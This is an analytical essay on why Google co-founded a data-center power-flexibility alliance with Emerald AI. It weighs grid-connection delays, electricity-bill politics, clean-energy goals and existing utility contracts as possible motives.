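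Google has tried other ways around slow grid connections, as we would expect if they were a major motive for joining the alliance. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* (Patel, 2026) describes a project with the energy company Intersect that will pair a data center with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas power. In October, Google also expanded its plan to pay homes and businesses to use less electricity. The alliance is one of several attempts to get power sooner, which makes it less likely that the demand-response contracts alone led Google to join.

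### Public anger over electricity bills

Pressure over electricity bills was growing at the same time. In March, Munis (2026) reported in *Google and Tesla know electricity is expensive* that Americans' electricity costs had risen by 30% between 2021 and 2025, and that Google was joining another energy coalition, Utilize. Earlier that month, in *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, Corio (2026) called energy the country's biggest constraint on growth and promised to explain how Google would protect ratepayers as its business grew. By the time it launched the alliance, Google had taken at least two other public steps that year in response to concern about electricity costs.

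Google had linked demand response to its reputation from the start. The Hill's *Google strikes agreements with 2 grid operators to restructure data center demand* reported that in August 2025 Corio described the first contracts as part of being "a good grid citizen". Sivaram used almost the same phrase at the alliance's launch. The companies were making the same public argument, but "good citizen" is too common an expression to show that Emerald AI borrowed it from Google.

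The effect of anger over bills on Google's decision is harder to judge than the effect of slow connections. Google benefits directly from connecting sooner. Lower bills for other people help it mainly by making regulators and local officials more willing to approve its projects, and flexibility may not have that effect. Hermantown residents kept protesting after Google agreed to the Minnesota contract, and Michigan's attorney general still wanted better protection for customers after seeing DTE's proposal.

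Paying other people to use less electricity can create a public relations problem. Cooter (2026), in *Google will pay you to use less power*, described the expanded virtual power plant as paying people to turn off their appliances so that others could use the electricity. The alliance gives Google a more appealing message because the data centers themselves change how they operate. Google has not said whether the alliance was meant to win over the public or mainly to persuade regulators, which makes it harder to judge how much this appeal mattered.

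### Was it about clean energy?

Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA And Google Want AI Data Centers To Give Power Back*, suggests two reasons for Google to join the alliance: it supports the company's goal of using carbon-free electricity around the clock, and it helps new data centers clear regulatory hurdles. The climate goal explains where Google's software came from, but it is harder to support as a reason for joining, because the alliance would also reward a data center for running its own generators, whatever fuel they used.

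Google's commitment to the goal has also become less certain. The company now calls it a "climate moonshot", Wittenberg reports, and the Texas project with Intersect includes gas. Terrell still connects demand response to the goal because it can let utilities delay new fossil-fuel plants while they look for carbon-free resources. That may benefit Google, but it doesn't explain well why the company helped found an alliance that takes no position on the source of the power.

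### Why Google and not its competitors?

Slow connections and anger over bills affect every company that builds very large data centers. These problems can explain why Google wanted new rules, but not why it became a founder of the alliance while Amazon, Microsoft and Meta did not join. Atkinson named Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies whose comments to FERC supported similar approaches, yet neither was a launch partner. Wanting faster connections for flexible data centers was evidently not enough to make a company join.

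Google's contracts are one plausible difference between it and its competitors. A company that has already promised five utilities that it will cut its power use takes on less new risk by calling for a system that rewards such cuts. It also has less to fear from a rule requiring proof of the cuts, if its own work. A competitor that has promised little would first have to find out how much of its computing can wait and which customers would accept the delay.

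But Google also has more control over its computing than a company that mainly rents out machines, and it hired the lead author of the study behind the alliance's best-known argument. Meta helped found EPRI's DCFlex program but didn't become a partner in the alliance, so a company interested in testing flexible data centers doesn't necessarily support the lobbying campaign.

People at Google also had personal connections to Emerald AI. Jeff Dean invested in the startup, and Tomás's *Emerald AI launches after raising $24.5M in seed funding* lists Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, among its supporters, without specifying what her support involved. Both connections date from the startup's public launch in July 2025, a month before Google announced its first machine-learning contracts. They could have made cooperation easier, but there is no public evidence that Dean or Brandt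 took part in the decision to found the alliance.

The effect of the contracts cannot be isolated, because there are only four large operators to compare and they differ in many ways. Most plausibly, Google wanted faster connections, saw common rules as a way to get them, and was an especially useful founder because it could cite existing contracts. The contracts therefore explain Google's prominence in the alliance better than its decision to join. They would seem even less important if Amazon or Microsoft joined later without comparable contracts. If new members signed such contracts before joining, that would suggest that a record of commitments to utilities matters more than the founders' statements have shown so far.
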